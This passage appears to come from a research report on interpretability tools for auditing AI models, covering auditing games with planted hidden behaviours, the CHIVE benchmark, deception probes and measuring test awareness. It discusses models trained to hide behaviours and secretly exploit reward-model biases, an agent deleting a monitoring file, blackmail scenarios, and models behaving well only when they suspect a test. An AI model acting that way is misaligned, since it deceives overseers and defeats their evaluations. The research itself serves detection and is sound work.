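Researchers often use auditing games to test whether these tools are useful. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give an investigator various tools, and see whether it can find the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was then trained not to confess to it. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make up to ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right.

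With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped with one type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. On these models, five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. For models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, internal tools made almost no difference on average.

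The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, without looking inside the target. It raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. The internal tools also helped to find some planted behaviours, but generating more outputs helped more.

Natural-language autoencoders did better in a harder game run by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned about supposed biases in reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and how to exploit them secretly. The investigator had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting these biases. Using the autoencoder and ordinary conversation, the investigator sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual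 habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

The researchers had made the autoencoder from a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the planted biases. It may sometimes have drawn on that information instead of the activation it was given. The source hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find a hidden behaviour, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what influenced a particular response.

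### CHIVE: a test on ordinary behaviour

Most developers face behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on cases of this kind, using the pipeline that found Gemma's error. They call it CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and it has four steps:

1. Sample. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
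2. Screen. A language model reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and fixes the yes/no question that will measure it.
3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt and samples again, typically 10 to 15 times, to find out what drives the behaviour and to rule out other explanations.
4. Verify. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only well-supported investigations go forward.

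The explanations may still be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues take the right answers from the measured results of the edits instead. As described earlier, a shift of at least 50 percentage points yields a true claim, and a shift of at most 15 yields a false one. The false claims are plausible, because the investigating agent had thought each edit promising enough to try.

The test measured whether a tool helps predict these results. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and one claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In one condition it had no tool, and in the others it could consult one tool up to five times. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Guessing scores 0.5.

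| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning, and for the full set of claims before filtering. The tools still gave no gain when Karvonen and colleagues varied how much the predictor could see, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings.

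The scores in the first column are encouraging for graders, because they show that a strong model reading a single transcript can predict fairly well whether a given edit will matter. But the claim it was given already specified the edit, whereas a grader writing a rationale has to think of the cause itself and rarely has to commit to a prediction.

### Why the tools added nothing

The tools changed some of the predictor's answers but did not improve its accuracy overall. When the natural-language autoencoder led Opus to reverse an answer, Opus usually switched to predicting that the edit would make no difference. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones.

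Karvonen and colleagues looked through the autoencoder's descriptions for the 479 true claims in a subset of the test. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but those the predictor had requested stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every word in the transcript raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the transcript.

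A description can mislead even if it is accurate. In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool to look up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only once, as the default setting of a different tool. The descriptions at this point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. But changing it eliminated the behaviour. Gemma may well have represented xqc as a famous streamer, but that wasn't why it used the name.

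Similar tools helped in auditing games because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a planted behaviour often shows up as something foreign. In one game, researchers train a model to keep a particular word secret. An investigator can often find the word by checking which concepts are active just before the model replies and picking one that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a default setting, so it is harder to pick out from the hundreds of other things the model has represented.

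The predictor in this test could read the target's internals but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues had to impose this restriction because the right answer was itself the result of an intervention. A predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment, and one that could alter activations would come close to doing so. But the restriction also ruled out the step that made the Texas experiment convincing. The result is therefore evidence against explaining behaviour by reading activations, not against mechanistic explanation in general. Activations may lack the causal information, in which case researchers would have to study circuits or weights, or better tools may be able to extract it.

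It's also unclear how often researchers need these tools to think of a cause. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the help of natural-language autoencoders. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. The cause that Fraser-Taliente's team had found was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the rigged calculator, Opus 4.1 and 4.5 put it first every time. CHIVE measures performance on the harder task of telling which of several reasonable guesses is right.

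### Could the graded model report on itself?

If a model has information about its own internal states that an outsider lacks, training might teach it to report that information without a separate tool. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved a great deal, to about the level Opus 4.8 reached by reading the same transcripts.

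That could mean that the models had learned to consult their internal states, or just that they had learned from the training examples how such models tend to behave. To find out which, the researchers used the cross-training comparison mentioned earlier, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned from the same 23,944 examples of one model's behaviour. A model with privileged access to itself should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, but neither did.

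Other studies have found mixed evidence of privileged access. Binder and colleagues (2024) found none in tests with planted hints, but Belinda Li and colleagues (2026) found some, using the same pair of models as Karvonen and colleagues. The effect may be sensitive to small changes in the experiment. Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general habits before it can benefit from any privileged access, and that would take more examples when the behaviours are as varied as CHIVE's.

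Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations included confident claims about which specific edits would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found modest gains, perhaps because their questions were simpler and more uniform.

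### Present in the network, but is it the cause?

A model can represent something that has no bearing on what it does, as in the xqc example. This can also mislead linear probes, the simple classifiers that Zheng and colleagues used on graders. Gupta and colleagues tested two published probes meant to detect deception in a model's activations. They made up honest cases that look like deception, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, and a translator translating one. The probes often labelled these as deceptive. The researchers who built the probes had acknowledged that the probes can respond to the topic of deception rather than to deception itself.

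A false alarm like this would be particularly persuasive alongside a grader's rationale. The same suspicious wording in the transcript may lead the grader to label an agent deceptive and also trigger the probe. A developer may then mistake the two results for independent evidence of deception.

An explanation of a mechanism can also be wrong even if it reproduces a model's behaviour perfectly. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that different internal mechanisms can produce identical outputs, and that standard methods can find convincing explanations even in random networks. They compare this to a well-known brain-scanning study that appeared to find activity in a dead salmon. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the model, not just check that an explanation matches its outputs.

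Gupta and colleagues give a study by Arditi and colleagues (2024) as a good example. The researchers found a direction in the activations of several open-weight models that seemed to control whether the models refused a request. When they removed this direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests hardly changed. The scores matter because a badly damaged model might stop refusing simply because it could no longer do much.

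In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) turns this kind of check into a standard for claims about how models explain themselves. He gave small models questions with a note saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong answer. In three models, the note raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but when he asked the models why they had chosen it, they rarely mentioned the expert. This could mean that the explanation makes no use of the note, or that the note influences the explanation without appearing in it. The text is the same in both cases, so he examined the models' internals.

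His main point is that four findings are easy to confuse: information is present in a network, an analysis attributes an effect to the part that holds it, altering that part changes the output, and the model uses the information. The first three don't establish the fourth, because altering almost any part of a network can change its output. The remedy is a control that goes through the same procedure but is unrelated to the information.

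In one experiment, Eftekharizadeh copied internal states from the run in which a model answered into the run in which it explained its answer. This shifted the explanation by 0.194 on his scale. Copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting states from another run, whatever they contained. The first shift is therefore weak evidence that the explanation uses whatever drove the answer.

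In another, he found a direction that encoded which option the expert had named, and removed it. With $\theta$ for the effect of doing so and $\theta_0$ for the effect of removing a control direction, he calculated

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|},$$

the share of the effect that has nothing to do with the expert's choice. To pass, $R$ had to be reliably below 0.5. In the model with the largest effect, a random direction of similar shape had much less effect than the real one, so an ordinary control would have suggested success. But a direction that he fitted in exactly the same way after scrambling the labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

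By this standard, some of the evidence above needs stricter controls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their "penalty" edit with a random change to the activations, the kind of control that proved too weak here. A better control would edit an irrelevant word in the same description and then follow the same steps. The Texas experiment is stronger evidence, because a general disturbance is unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

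When a test fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the use of the information is "not established", since the model could use it by a route he didn't test. He reports that a fourth model passed one of his tests, but he doesn't treat this as proof. The real edit and the control had changed the model's activations by different amounts, and changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer.

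In the equivalent experiment on the agent that deleted a monitoring file, a researcher would first find the agent's representation of the file as part of its oversight, if it has one. The researcher would then suppress that representation and rerun the agent from just before the deletion. If the agent wanted to escape oversight, it should now usually leave the file alone, but if it took the file for clutter, it should still delete it. To check whether any disturbance has the same effect, the researcher would also suppress the agent's representation of something unrelated about the file, such as its size. No grader could do this from a transcript, and it would be a lot of work even for a specialist.

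### When no prompt edit will do

For most behaviours that CHIVE can study, testing a prompt edit is cheaper and more reliable than looking inside the model. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model. The case for internal tools is strongest when nobody can cleanly add or remove a suspected cause by editing a prompt.

A model's unspoken belief that someone is testing it is an important example. Suppose an agent leaves a monitoring file alone during a safety test, and a grader writes that it "respected human oversight". If the agent behaved well only because it suspected a test, the rationale gives the wrong cause, and the agent may behave differently in real use. Adding "this is not a test" to the prompt wouldn't reliably show whether suspicion was the cause, since the sentence might itself arouse suspicion. The chain of thought may not mention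 the suspicion either. Singh and colleagues had to allow for this possibility with Kimi K2.5.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They took descriptions of 50 random words in each response and counted the response as aware if any of them referred to a test. They couldn't check this against the model's real beliefs, so they checked whether the rate moved as it should in three comparisons:

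- Tests against real use. The rate was above 5% for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in what it wrote. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 counted as aware.
- Steering. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards those of a model that has been told about a test, the rate rose on all six evaluations they tried. When they pushed the other way, it fell.
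- Realism. When they rewrote the questions to sound like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

This is a sensible way to validate a measurement when there is no known right answer to check it against. It works even if some descriptions are false, as long as the rate rises and falls with the model's belief that it is being tested. But the comparisons don't fully distinguish that belief from the topic of testing. Both coding sessions that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations, which is the same kind of false alarm as a deception probe reacting to an actor. The steering could likewise introduce the concept of testing without making the model believe it is being tested.

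The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness than the model had expressed openly in its writing, apparently because 50 words are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

Karvonen and colleagues find their result discouraging because developers most need internal tools for questions whose answers cannot be checked any other way, and the tools did not help even when the answers could be checked. But detecting whether a certain thought is present is easier than finding what caused an action, and natural-language autoencoders have been shown to detect thoughts at least roughly. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about a test, but an autoencoder's description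 at one point read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That is a good reason to doubt that the run shows how Opus would behave in a real situation. To find out whether the suspicion caused Opus to hold back, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether Opus then chose blackmail.
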